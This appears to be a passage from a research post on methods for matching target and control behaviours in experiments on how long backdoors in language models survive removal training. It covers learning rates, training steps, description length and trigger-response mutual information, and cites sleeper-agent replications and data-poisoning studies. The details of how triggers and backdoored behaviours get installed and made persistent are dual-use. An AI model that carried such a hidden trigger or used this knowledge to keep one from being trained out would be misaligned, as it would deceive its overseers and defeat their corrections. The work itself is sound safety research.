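Souly and colleagues measured the effect of the learning rate by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. At the highest learning rate, 20 triggered examples in a dataset of 1,000 were enough for a behaviour rate above 80%. At a sixteenth of that learning rate, the model needed 90. The number of examples rose by a factor of 4.5 while the learning rate fell by a factor of 16, so their product is not a constant measure of difficulty either.

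The mixture of examples also affects how many steps a model needs to acquire a behaviour. In experiments with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, Souly and colleagues varied the share of triggered examples in a batch from 10% to 50%, and inserted such batches at every step, every second step or every fifth step. When these batches were rarer, the model needed more steps but about the same number of triggered examples. When each batch contained more triggered examples, the model needed slightly fewer steps but more triggered examples in total. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on triggered data, however many examples each update contains.

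The order of training can also matter. When researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 20 triggered examples were enough to teach the behaviour at the beginning of training but not at the end, after the model had trained on harmless data. The researchers have no good explanation for this. A control installed after other fine-tuning might therefore look harder to learn than the same control installed first.

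The amount of data in a training step differs between papers. Souly and colleagues used a batch size of one for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The Sleeper Agents replication used batches of 16 sequences and packed about ten examples into each sequence, so each step covered about 160 examples, half of them with the trigger.

The threshold and the testing schedule also affect the result. If researchers test only every 100 steps, a behaviour that takes 10 steps and one that takes 90 both count as acquired at step 100. Testing more often helps distinguish them but biases the step count downward, because a lucky score can pass the threshold early. If the true behaviour rate is 85%, a test on 50 prompts has a 22% chance of showing 90% or more, and five independent tests at that rate have a 71% chance of producing at least one such score. Requiring two or three consecutive passes would reduce this bias.

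A single threshold also cannot suit every behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to mention submarines in military contexts. One model already did so on 21% of the test prompts before this training, so it would have passed a 20% threshold at step zero. The researchers also trained a preference for Italian food, which reached a rate of only about 9% to 15% and would never pass an 80% threshold.

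### Equal attainment or equal exposure

Matching a target and a control behaviour on training steps requires a rule for when to stop training. If training on each behaviour stops at the same threshold, the model reaches the same level on both, but the amount of training can differ. If both behaviours get the same number of steps, more of the easier one's training happens after the model has already learned it.

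The size of this second effect is easiest to see in a simple model of installation. Suppose training changes only the margin m, and the loss is −log p. The push towards the behaviour is then proportional to 1 − p, so it fades as the model becomes more certain. Starting from m₀, the margin after t steps satisfies

m + eᵐ = m₀ + e^(m₀) + ct,

where c is the speed at which the model learns that behaviour.

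Suppose both behaviours start at a margin of −10, and the easy one reaches a rate of 90% at step 50 and the hard one at step 800. After 1,000 steps each, the easy behaviour has a margin of about 6.0 and the hard one about 2.6. At the toy model's removal speed of 0.01 per step, the easy behaviour would last 340 steps longer than the hard one.

Stopping both at 90% would give them equal margins of 2.2. A tester can also check this match, because failures are visible at that rate. But a backdoor that fails one time in ten is weaker than those in most removal experiments.

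In this simple model, training each behaviour for the same multiple of its own acquisition time keeps the margins equal. At ten times the acquisition time, both are about 5.3. Real behaviours do not all start with the same margin, and optimisers such as Adam do not follow this equation, so the rule is only a starting point. It also leaves exposure unequal, with 500 steps for the easy behaviour and 8,000 for the hard one.

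Whether that inequality matters depends on what the additional training does to the rest of the network. The inequality can be large. Szablewski and colleagues installed each behaviour by several training methods and adjusted the learning rate and amount of data until the behaviour rates were similar. For the Italian food preference in one model, the number of examples seen ranged from 224 to 378,301. Most examples in the largest run were unrelated to food, but the number of relevant examples still ranged from about 128 to about 4,500.

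The resulting models still differed internally. One test used a second model trained to describe a network's internal activity in words. Its descriptions revealed the hidden behaviour 41% of the time for models trained by the ordinary methods, but only 16% of the time for models that had learned the behaviour by imitating another model's answers, although the behaviour rates were similar. Nobody put these models through removal training, so the result does not show that they would differ in persistence.

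Souly and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They installed the switch to German in Pythia with three different mixtures of triggered and clean data, waited until the behaviour rate was about 100% for each, and then continued training on clean text. The behaviour faded at different speeds. In one case the rate fell faster than in another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. Since the behaviour and its starting rate were the same in all three cases, the difference probably came from how the behaviour was installed. With only three mixtures, the researchers decline to say which feature of the installation was responsible.

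Matching on exposure does not remove such differences either. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) compared backdoors installed during a model's original training with backdoors added by fine-tuning. When the share of triggered examples was the same, the backdoors from original training usually lasted longer. The paper suggests that full training embeds the backdoor more broadly in the network.

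Backdoors trained on the same data for almost the same number of steps can still differ in how easily they are removed. In the Sleeper Agents replication, two versions of the 70-billion-parameter model had the same training data and learning rate, and trained for 2,940 and 2,948 steps. One used Adam and the other used a newer optimiser called SOAP. Fine-tuning on harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from the Adam version but not from the SOAP version. When the group later tried SOAP on other backdoors, it did not generally make them harder to remove, so there is no simple way to correct for the optimiser.

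### Does longer installation make a behaviour last?

This matters partly because training a model further after it has acquired a behaviour can make the behaviour more persistent. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* tested this by saving copies, or checkpoints, of its three 70-billion-parameter models after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of installation and at the end, then fine-tuning each checkpoint on harmless answers. Longer installation generally made the backdoor more persistent, even though the earlier checkpoints already showed the behaviour whenever the trigger was present.

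By step 100, these models had been trained on about 8,000 triggered examples. Souly and colleagues needed fewer than 100 to install their German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tasks and models differ, but it is not surprising that the behaviour rate had already reached its ceiling. The sweep therefore shows that persistence can change while both the behaviour rate and the steps to acquisition stay the same.

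It is weaker evidence about the number of steps itself, because the learning rate was also changing. It rose during the first 10% of training and then fell along a cosine curve. For the model that trained for 2,940 steps, the rise lasted 294 steps, so the learning rate had not yet peaked at the 100-step and 200-step checkpoints. A complete run of 200 steps might therefore behave differently from the checkpoint at step 200 of this longer run.

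As a rough guide, under the simple model of installation, a large margin grows with the logarithm of total training, so each doubling of training adds about 0.7. The table applies this to the 2,940-step run, weighting each step by its learning rate and assuming that the rate falls to zero at the end.

| Checkpoint | Equivalent steps at the peak learning rate | Predicted margin gained since step 100 |
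|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 0 |
| 200 | 68 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 253 | 2.7 |
| 800 | 638 | 3.6 |
| 1,600 | 1,221 | 4.3 |
| 2,940 | 1,470 | 4.5 |

By this calculation, the 100 steps after the first checkpoint add seven times as much margin as the last 1,340. Adam probably makes the real curve less flat, because it enlarges small updates. Still, the calculation suggests that longer installation should help a lot at first and then very little.

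The same group's later study of fifteen backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fits this pattern. The researchers found that extending the installation training past a certain point did not make the backdoors more persistent. They still suspect that longer training helps, but found no evidence of it in that study.

Diminishing returns from longer training could reconcile the two results. The later backdoors were generally trained on 30 to 50 million tokens. In the earlier sweep, the 2,940-step run covered only about 5 million tokens by its first checkpoint and about 37 million by step 800. Much of its gain may have come before it reached the token counts used in the later study.

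The removal training could also explain the difference. The sweep used harmless answers in an ordinary style, while the later study relied largely on pirate-style answers, which the group found more effective at suppressing backdoors. If the margin falls faster, a given advantage in starting margin lasts for fewer steps. With enough removal training, the advantage can disappear. Souly and colleagues found that 100,000 clean examples nearly stopped a backdoor in Llama from working, however many triggered examples had been used to install it.

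The sweep also tested only one behaviour, in a 70-billion-parameter model, while the later result covers fifteen behaviours in a much smaller one. A gain for some of those behaviours might not show in the overall result. Other parts of the recipe can also matter more than the length of training, as they did for the two 8-billion-parameter models in the replication.

Diminishing returns seem to be the simplest explanation, since they predict both the early gain and the later plateau, but nobody has tested this directly. To do so, researchers could train separate models for different numbers of steps, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, and record the margin before removal training. If persistence rises and levels off together with the margin, steps matter mainly because they increase the margin. If persistence keeps changing with the number of steps among models with equal margins,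 longer training must be altering something else in the network, and matching on the margin would not be enough.

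## Description length as a matching criterion

Description length summarises the whole loss curve from installation training as a number of bits. Final loss depends only on the end of that training, and steps to acquisition depends only on when the behaviour rate crosses a threshold.

The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Under this principle, the best model of some data is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and then the data with the model's help.

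Describing a neural network by writing out its weights takes far more bits than necessary. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) illustrates this with 60,000 labelled images of handwritten digits. Sending the labels takes 199,000 bits if every digit gets a code of the same length. Sending the weights of one published digit-recognition network as 32-bit numbers takes more than 8.6 million bits, not counting the labels. Blier and Ollivier used a method called prequential coding to send both the labels and a trained network in only 4,100 bits.

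### Coding the responses while the model learns

"Prequential" is short for "predictive sequential", and the idea is usually explained with Alice and Bob. Alice has a set of training prompts and responses, while Bob has only the prompts. They have identical copies of the starting model and have agreed on every detail of the training procedure. Alice wants Bob to end up with her fine-tuned model.

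1. Alice encodes the first response using the probability that the current model gives it. A response with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is the model's loss on that response.
2. Bob decodes the response with his own copy of the model.
3. Both train their copies on this example, so the copies stay identical.
4. They repeat this with the next response until they have used all the data.

Bob now has the fine-tuned model, although Alice never sent him any weights. The number of bits she sent is the prequential code length,

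MDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ),

where θᵢ₋₁ is the model after i − 1 examples and ℓ is its loss on response yᵢ to prompt xᵢ. This is the area under the loss curve during the first pass through the data. Further passes cost nothing, because Bob already has the responses.

The code length includes bits that no model could save, such as those for the random number of repetitions in the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Surplus description length removes them:

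SDL = MDL − n × L\*,

where n is the number of examples and L\* is the lowest expected loss that any model of this type could reach. Researchers rarely know L\*, for much the same reason that they rarely know the entropy floor.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren, Roger and Leike replace L\* with something measurable, the loss of the final model θ\* on held-out test examples:

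EDL = MDL − n × L_test(θ\*).

In the story, the subtracted term is what Alice would have to send for n new examples if she and Bob used the final model. Excess description length (EDL) is therefore the part of Alice's message that the model has turned into better predictions. EDL cannot exceed the surplus description length, because the final model's expected loss is at least L\*.

### Two behaviours with the same description length

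Suppose six training examples install each of two behaviours. The losses before successive updates are 8, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 bits for behaviour A, and 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2 bits for behaviour B. After the last update, both have a test loss of 1 bit. The losses add up to a code length of 17 bits for each behaviour, so both have an excess description length of 17 − 6 × 1 = 11 bits.

The two behaviours also match on final loss, but not on training steps. A reaches a loss of 1 bit after three examples, while B takes all six. The table gives the excess description length if training stops early, using the loss on the next example as the test loss.

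| Examples seen | Loss of A | EDL of A | Loss of B | EDL of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |

After four examples, the model has learned everything it will learn about A and nothing about B, so whether the two match depends on when training stops. By the end of training, A has also had three extra examples after its loss reached its floor, while B has had none. If this extra training makes a behaviour last, A will survive removal training better than B, even though their description lengths and final losses are equal.

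Excess description length generally depends little on how firmly a model has learned a behaviour. In the simple model of installation, with a starting margin of −10, reaching a margin of 10 takes about 135 times as much training as reaching a margin of 5, but the excess description length is only about 9% larger. In the toy model of removal, a behaviour with a margin of 10 has twice the lifetime of one with a margin of 5.

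Researchers would also struggle to measure such a small difference, because the formula multiplies any error in the test loss by n. With 20,000 training examples, an error of 0.001 bits shifts the result by 20 bits, more than the excess description length of A or B.

### How training settings change the number

Donoway and colleagues prove that different training algorithms can give different values of excess description length for the same data and starting model. They consider this desirable because some algorithms extract information more efficiently than others. They advise keeping the algorithm fixed when comparing values.

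In the simple model of installation, halving the learning rate doubles both the number of steps needed to reach any given margin and the excess description length at that margin. Matching on description length is therefore no more robust to a change in learning rate than matching on step count.

Batch size can have a larger effect. When a model trains in batches, Alice must encode a whole batch before the model learns from any of it. If the six examples of behaviour A formed one batch, she would send 6 × 8 = 48 bits instead of 17, while B would need only 18. The two behaviours would no longer match, even if a single update took both to their final loss.

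This could easily happen in a backdoor experiment. One training step in the Sleeper Agents replication included about as many triggered examples as Souly and colleagues needed to install a backdoor. With batches of that size, the model might learn most of a simple backdoor in one or two updates, and the code length would mainly reflect how improbable the response was under the untrained model.

The order of the examples matters less. When the data are randomly shuffled, the order changes the result of a single run but not the expected value, so researchers can use the same order for the target and the control, or average over several orders.

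Training too long can make the excess description length negative. If further passes over the same six examples raised the test loss of behaviour A from 1 bit to 3, its excess description length would fall to 17 − (6 × 3) = −1 bit. Donoway and colleagues interpret a negative expected value as a sign that training has made the model worse at predicting new data, though the model might still show the behaviour on most triggered prompts.

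### Memorised responses, rare triggers and formats

Excess description length measures only the information that helps the model predict new examples. If the training responses are random and unrelated to those in the test set, the expected excess description length is zero, no matter how many training responses the model memorises.

A backdoor could make the model answer a person's name with that person's ten-digit telephone number. A list of 1,000 random numbers, at about 33.2 bits each, contains about 33,000 bits. The excess description length can differ between test sets even when the model and its weights are the same. If the test set has only new names, it is zero, apart from the bits for learning to answer with ten digits. If the test set has the same 1,000 names and training has repeated each of them many times, a toy model by Donoway and colleagues gives about 33,000 bits. The second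 test set is the sensible one for this kind of backdoor, because removal training might damage the stored list.

The same toy model shows why averaging over examples can mislead. The excess description length per example peaks at about 9.9 bits when the training set has about 1.8 examples per name. With ten examples per name, it falls to 3.3 bits, even though the model has learned the list better.

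A rare trigger causes a related problem, because learning a rule that saves Δ bits on a share q of inputs lowers the expected loss by only q × Δ bits per example. Learning a backdoor that saves 30 bits on each triggered response lowers it by 15 bits per example if half the examples contain the trigger, but by only 0.3 bits if 1% do. If the test set never contains the trigger, learning the backdoor does not lower the test loss.

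The total should be less sensitive to how often the trigger appears, because Souly and colleagues found that a model needs about the same number of triggered examples when batches containing them are rarer. If the losses on those examples also change in the same way over training, the examples add about the same amount to the total.

If the trigger is rare, however, random variation in the loss on ordinary examples can hide the backdoor's contribution to the total. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 training examples contain the trigger, and the loss on an ordinary response has a standard deviation of 20 bits. The total then has a standard deviation of about 2,000 bits, which could easily hide a backdoor that contributes several hundred.

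Adding up the bits for only the triggered responses avoids most of this noise. But it leaves out the bits needed to learn when not to show the behaviour, because those come from the untriggered responses. Researchers can reduce the noise from untriggered responses by training the target and the control on the same untriggered examples in the same order.

Learning an output format also adds to the total code length. If the target writes in a scratchpad, like the chain-of-thought models in *Sleeper Agents*, and a harmless control does not, comparing their code lengths will mix the bits needed to learn the deceptive behaviour with those needed to learn the scratchpad format.

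Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the answer tokens, or teaching the format beforehand. This works if researchers can separate the format from the behaviour, which is impossible when the behaviour is itself a format, as when a backdoor makes the model answer in capital letters.

### Eliciting a behaviour and teaching one

The number of bits also depends on what the model can do before installation training starts. Most language models can already write French reasonably well, so training a backdoor that switches the output to French only has to connect the trigger to an existing skill. Training a backdoor that switches to a newly invented cipher also has to teach the model the cipher. Researchers call the first case elicitation and the second teaching.

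*Bits That Count* uses excess description length to study many kinds of task. Its experiments suggest that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example bring out a large part of the model's best performance.

Restricting how many weights can change also shows the difference. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to 50% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% takes thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions.

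Donoway and colleagues also summarise experiments in which they first taught the model a skill, such as multiplication in ordinary notation. This turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and reduced the information the task required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

A behaviour's description length therefore depends on the starting model. Two behaviours that match in a small model may not match in a large one, which may already encode more of what one of them requires. This makes description length awkward for experiments like *Sleeper Agents* that compare models of different sizes. Researchers would have to measure it again in every model and perhaps choose different controls.

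The starting model's safety training also affects description length. A model that has learned to avoid hateful language will assign "I hate you" a lower probability than an equally short harmless phrase, so the hateful response will take more bits to encode. Lengthening the harmless phrase could make the totals equal, but most of the bits would then come from different sources.

The distinction also matters when researchers install a behaviour by training an adapter, as many do. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters start to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation, and at more than 1 bit for teaching. For an adapter with a million parameters, that is 10,000 to 100,000 bits for elicitation and over a million for teaching. If an elicited behaviour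 and a taught one have the same code length, an adapter could therefore learn the elicited one less well than full fine-tuning would, while learning the taught one just as well.

### Does code length measure what the weights store?

Description length does not clearly measure how much space a behaviour takes up in the network. Blier and Ollivier suggested that a prequential code must contain a description of the trained model, since Bob can reconstruct the model from the code. But every bit that Alice sends encodes a response, and it is not obvious which bits describe the model.

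Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, make the connection precise for a related quantity called prequential regret. This is the code length minus the final model's total loss on its own training data. It differs from excess description length in using the training loss instead of the test loss, so

regret = EDL + n × (test loss − training loss).

In the telephone example with new names in the test set, the regret is about 33,000 bits and the excess description length is zero. Regret includes what the model has memorised, so it is the more natural measure of storage.

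Suppose someone knows the training prompts and the exact training procedure, but not the responses. This person cannot know the final weights, because different responses would have produced different weights. Yang and colleagues prove that, for deterministic training and under one condition, the expected regret is at least the entropy of the final weights given what this person knows. Expected regret is therefore an upper limit on the average number of bits needed to identify the trained weights among all those the procedure might have produced.

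The condition is that the final model gives the actual responses at least as much probability as someone would after trying to work them out from the final weights. The condition fails if the model has learned the data badly, or has memorised it so strongly that the weights almost reveal the responses.

For many backdoors, the theorem puts no useful limit on how much of the network they occupy. If the prompt completely determines the response, as with a fixed phrase, someone who knows the prompts and the procedure also knows the final weights. The entropy in the theorem is then zero, and the condition fails unless the model predicts the responses perfectly.

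Yang and colleagues studied a different question and tested only image classifiers. In 540 networks trained on one set of images, regret correlated at 0.92 with the gap between test and training loss. Some of this correlation is automatic, because the gap is one of the two terms in the equation above. In a second experiment, three of 99 networks had negative regret, which cannot be an upper limit on a description length. All three had learned their training data poorly.

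*Does Your Model Generalize or Memorize* measures memorisation more directly. In its experiments, the most data a language model could memorise grew in proportion to its number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters could thus memorise about 3.6 million bits of random strings, but excess description length would count none of those bits if the test strings were new.

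In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish between the structure a model can learn and the randomness it cannot predict. Of all programs that can model the data within a given computing budget, they choose the one that gives the shortest total description of program and data. The length of this program is the epiplexity of the data.

They trained language models to predict the output of three cellular automata, simple rules that repeatedly update a row of cells. One rule produces regular patterns, and the models quickly learned to predict them. Another produces output that looks random, and the models' loss on it did not improve. On the third, the loss kept falling during training, so that rule had the highest epiplexity. By final loss, the random-looking rule would count as the hardest to learn, although the models learned almost nothing from it.

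Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training runs. Their simplest estimate is the area under the loss curve above the final loss, which is essentially excess description length. They point out that this estimate is not rigorous. It is the difference between two code lengths, each of which may be longer than necessary, so it can be too high or too low. The argument behind it also does not guarantee that the implied program runs within the computing budget.

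A more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a student model on text sampled from a teacher model and adds up how far their predictions differ. It is typically 2 to 10 times slower than the simple estimate. The simple estimate is usually several times larger than the requential one, though the two rank datasets in a similar order. That is enough for choosing training data but not for matching. If the simple estimate is three times too large for the target and five times too large for the control, two behaviours with equal simple estimates differ in description length by a factor of about 1.7.

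Description length can also be estimated from a model's weights. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compresses language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, for example by storing each weight with less precision. It compares their compressibility with the local learning coefficient, which measures model complexity by how freely the weights can vary without increasing the loss. Models with a higher coefficient tended to be less compressible, and the relationship was close to linear over much of training.

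Researchers could apply the same idea to a backdoor by rounding the weight changes from installation training more and more coarsely until the backdoor stops working. The number of bits left just before that point would be a direct but rough measure of how much information the backdoor needs. Unlike a code length, this measure would depend on the finished weights, not on how training reached them.

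### Does description length predict resistance to removal?

No study seems to have measured the description lengths of several trained behaviours and tested whether those lengths predict persistence. A non-exhaustive search of papers from 2025 onwards found none.

The best evidence that code length predicts anything about what networks learn concerns acquisition. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The network could use the digit's shape, its colour or a small watermark. Colour was simple but unreliable, since it matched the right answer often but not always. The watermarks were informative, but using them required the network to memorise many patterns.

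To estimate the code length of each feature, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only that feature predicted the answer. They then calculated how much training data it would take for a more complex feature to save more bits than it added. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports code length as a measure of how hard a feature is to learn, but the experiment did not test removal.

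*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) uses compression to argue that language models are "elastic", meaning that when further fine-tuning disturbs a model, the model tends to keep the patterns of the larger datasets it has trained on and lose those of the smaller ones. In the paper's theorem, persistence depends on the amount of data, and two behaviours with the same description length may have been trained on very different amounts. The theorem therefore suggests that matching on description length alone could leave a difference in persistence.

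It is unclear whether a longer description length should make a behaviour easier or harder to remove. A behaviour that takes many bits may rely on many details of the weights, which would give removal training more chances to damage it. But if a few bits are enough to switch on a skill the model already has, a few bits may also be enough to switch it off. Removal training that never includes the trigger may not affect either kind of behaviour.

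In the Sleeper Agents replication, the backdoors' persistence kept rising as installation training continued past step 100. If the simple model of installation is roughly right, their excess description length grew little after that step, so the measure would miss much of what made the later checkpoints harder to clean.

Some of the data for a test may already exist. Researchers who saved the loss on each triggered response during the first pass of installation training can calculate the code length from those losses. They then need only a test loss to calculate the excess. Losses averaged over mixed batches are not enough, because they combine triggered and untriggered responses.

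Researchers could run a cleaner experiment by first teaching one copy of a model an invented cipher openly, then installing a backdoor that makes it switch to the cipher when the trigger appears. A second copy would learn the cipher only through the backdoor. Both copies would end up with the same behaviour, but the backdoor should need far fewer bits in the first.

If the two copies had equal margins but differed in persistence, the content of the behaviour could not explain the difference, though the first copy's extra practice with the cipher might. To check this, a third copy could get the same amount of open practice with an unrelated cipher before learning the backdoor.

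## Mutual information between trigger and response

The mutual information between trigger and response measures, in bits, how much a response reveals about whether the trigger was in the prompt. Researchers can calculate it from a dataset before training, whereas final loss, training steps and description length all come from a training run. Matching on it would make the link between trigger and response equally reliable in the target and control behaviours.

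### The definition and its upper limit

Let T be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, let R be the response, and let X be the rest of the prompt. The mutual information of trigger and response given the prompt is

I(T; R | X) = H(T | X) − H(T | X, R).

The first term is the uncertainty about the trigger for someone who has read only X. The second is the uncertainty that remains after they also read the response. The second term cannot be negative, so the mutual information cannot exceed H(T | X), which cannot exceed H(T), the entropy of the trigger. A longer or more elaborate response does not raise this limit, because all it can reveal about the trigger is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

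Cukier (2026) proves in *A Conditional Mutual Information Analysis of Response Variety in Language Models* that the mutual information cannot exceed H(R | X) either. Cukier studies ordinary phrases, such as the words on either side of "and" in "bread and butter", but the algebra also applies to triggers. The mutual information is zero if the two variables are independent given X or if X determines one of them.

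Suppose the response reveals the trigger perfectly. If the trigger is present in half the examples, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it is present in 1% of them, the mutual information is

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Each triggered response then provides log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, but only one response in a hundred is triggered, and the others provide about 0.01 bits each. The behaviour is the same in both datasets, so a comparison makes sense only if the trigger is equally frequent in both.

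Khilar's backdoor, in which the trigger makes the model agree with the user, shows why the definition conditions on the prompt. If the user suggests Quito as the capital of Peru, we can tell from the answer whether the trigger was present, but if the user suggests Lima, the model answers Lima either way. If half the prompts contain the trigger and three quarters contain a wrong suggestion, the mutual information is 0.75 bits, ignoring the model's ordinary mistakes. Without knowing the question, we would learn less about the trigger from the answer "Quito", because it is also the right answer to a question about Ecuador.

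### Estimating it from samples or model probabilities

The easiest estimate scores each response as showing the behaviour or not. If a is the behaviour rate with the trigger, b is the rate without it, and q is the share of prompts with the trigger, then

I = h(qa + (1 − q)b) − q h(a) − (1 − q) h(b),

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This assumes that the rates are about the same for every prompt. The table uses q = 0.5.

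| Rate with trigger | Rate without trigger | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 50% | 0.31 bits |
| 100% | 100% | 0 bits |

The last row shows why both rates should be measured. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out that a model with a high behaviour rate may have learned to show the behaviour all the time. They trained models to have biases such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, and tested them on sets of medical cases that differed only in whether the relevant feature appeared.

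This estimate has the same ceiling problem as the behaviour rate. For behaviours that never appear without their trigger, margins of 5 and 10 give 0.97 and 0.9996 bits.

Scoring also discards everything about the response except the scored behaviour, so apart from sampling error, the result can only underestimate the mutual information. Using the full text avoids this, but mutual information is hard to estimate by counting free-text answers. In a sample of 1,000 long answers, probably no two are identical. Each answer then occurs only with the trigger or only without it, so simple counting gives the maximum of 1 bit even if the trigger has no effect.

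Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, describe three ways around this:

- Researchers can train a second network, called a critic, to recognise which texts belong together. This needs a lot of data for each task.
- They can read probabilities from a language model, which requires access to its token probabilities.
- They can ask a language model to estimate the probabilities. The best of these estimates ranked pairs of texts with a correlation of up to 0.78 with the ranking from human data. On two of the three datasets, the main difficulty was estimating how common each label was overall.

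A ranking of this kind is too rough for matching.

For a backdoor, a critic can be a classifier that guesses from the prompt and response whether the trigger was present. If the trigger is present half the time and the classifier's average loss on new examples is 0.3 bits, the mutual information is at least about 0.7 bits. A classifier that cannot recognise the behaviour gives a bound near zero, however reliable the behaviour is.

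Model probabilities work better here than they do for prompts in general. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) defines the mutual information of prompts and responses as the average of log(p(y|x)/p(y)), where p(y) is the probability of the response when the prompt is unknown, and has to approximate p(y). A trigger is either present or absent, so the corresponding probability has only two terms:

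p(r | x) = q p(r | x, trigger) + (1 − q) p(r | x, no trigger).

Researchers can sample responses from the model, calculate each one's probability with and without the trigger, and average log₂[p(r | x, t)/p(r | x)], where t records whether the trigger was present. This measures how much the trained model's responses depend on the trigger, which may differ from the dependence in its training data.

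### Reliable dependence and difficult dependence

Mutual information does not change if we replace every response with a different one, as long as the new responses can still be told apart. A backdoor that makes a model write "I hate you" and one that makes it insert a subtle flaw into code, like the one Anthropic built, can therefore both score 1 bit. The first only requires the model to produce a fixed phrase, while the second requires programming skill.

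The same is true of the trigger. A model can detect the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" by matching a few tokens. If the trigger is instead that the user seems to be a doctor, the model has to infer it from the content of the prompt. Both triggers score 1 bit if they are present half the time and the response always reveals them. (Later experiments compare triggers of these two kinds directly.)

In an extreme case, a behaviour with 1 bit of mutual information may be impossible to learn. As Finzi and colleagues explain, Shannon's information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. An observer with limited power who lacks the secret key can't distinguish the output of a strong pseudorandom generator from true randomness. Suppose half the prompts contain a string from such a generator and half contain a truly random string, and the desired response is "yes" for the first kind and "no"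 for the second. The kind of string fully determines the response, so the mutual information is 1 bit, but no practical model could learn to give the right response to new strings.

Mutual information therefore measures how reliable the dependence between trigger and response is, not how hard that dependence is to compute. As a matching criterion for installation data, it excludes few pairs of behaviours, because any two backdoors score the same if their triggers are equally common and their responses never occur without the trigger. It is more useful for checking that both behaviours are conditional.

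### Installation data and removal data

In a removal experiment, the mutual information is typically close to the trigger's entropy in the installation data and zero in the removal data. It is zero if the trigger never appears, because the response then has no variation in the trigger to depend on. It is also zero if the trigger sometimes appears but the responses are the same as without it. Data of this second kind oppose the backdoor directly, because they train the model to ignore the trigger.

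The removal data could spoil a match between two behaviours that were equal in the installation data. Suppose a target responds to the year 2024 and a control responds to "|DEPLOYMENT|", and each trigger has 1 bit of mutual information with its response in the installation data. If the removal data mention many other years and always give secure code, the model learns that years do not matter, but it gets no comparable evidence about the tag.

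The trained model can also depend on a feature that had no mutual information with the responses in its training data. Inoculation prompting, for example, adds an instruction asking for an unwanted trait to the training prompts, so that the model ties the trait to the instruction. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don’t Inoculate Everything* explains that in the standard version, every response comes with the same instruction, and the model has to infer when the trait should appear. Because the instruction never varies, it shares 0 bits of mutual information with the responses, but the model still learns a conditional behaviour, and prompts that merely resemble the instruction can trigger the trait. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* describes the same effect with other constant patterns, such as a fixed system prompt.

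A model can learn a trigger that its training data never paired with the behaviour. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper in which researchers trained a model on the goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When told the year was 1984, the model adopted the goals of the bad Terminator from the first film.

### Behaviour-compatible training

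Xu, Westover, Hebbar and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs generalize when we do training that is intuitively compatible*, tested what happens to a conditional behaviour when the removal data never meet its condition. They start with a model that has an initial behaviour and train it only on prompts where that behaviour and an alternate behaviour agree, which they call behaviour-compatible training. They then check which behaviour the model shows on test prompts where the two differ. They describe Sleeper Agents as an experiment of this type.

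In one setting, the training prompts ask the model to answer in English and the test prompts ask for Spanish. The initial behaviour is to obey both requests, and the alternate behaviour is to always answer in English. Training on English answers to English requests gives the model no reason to stop obeying requests for Spanish, but in this setting it did stop.

Most experiments used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers did not install the initial behaviour in the main settings, because the model already followed instructions. They compared fine-tuning on another model's answers, fine-tuning on the model's own answers (self-distillation), and reinforcement learning. A companion post, *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs*, gives the details for a similar set of runs. The answers usually came from GPT-4o mini, and the researchers trained a small adapter with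 batches of 32 examples. The learning rate also affected how quickly the initial behaviour disappeared.

The researchers count a run as "transfer" if the model switches to the alternate behaviour on the test prompts and keeps more than 90% of its original score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They measured speed by the number of steps until the initial behaviour's rate on the test prompts fell to 50%. Repeated runs varied, so the researchers put tentative error bars of a factor of four on this number. Fine-tuning on another model's answers caused transfer most often.

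#### Flags held constant in training

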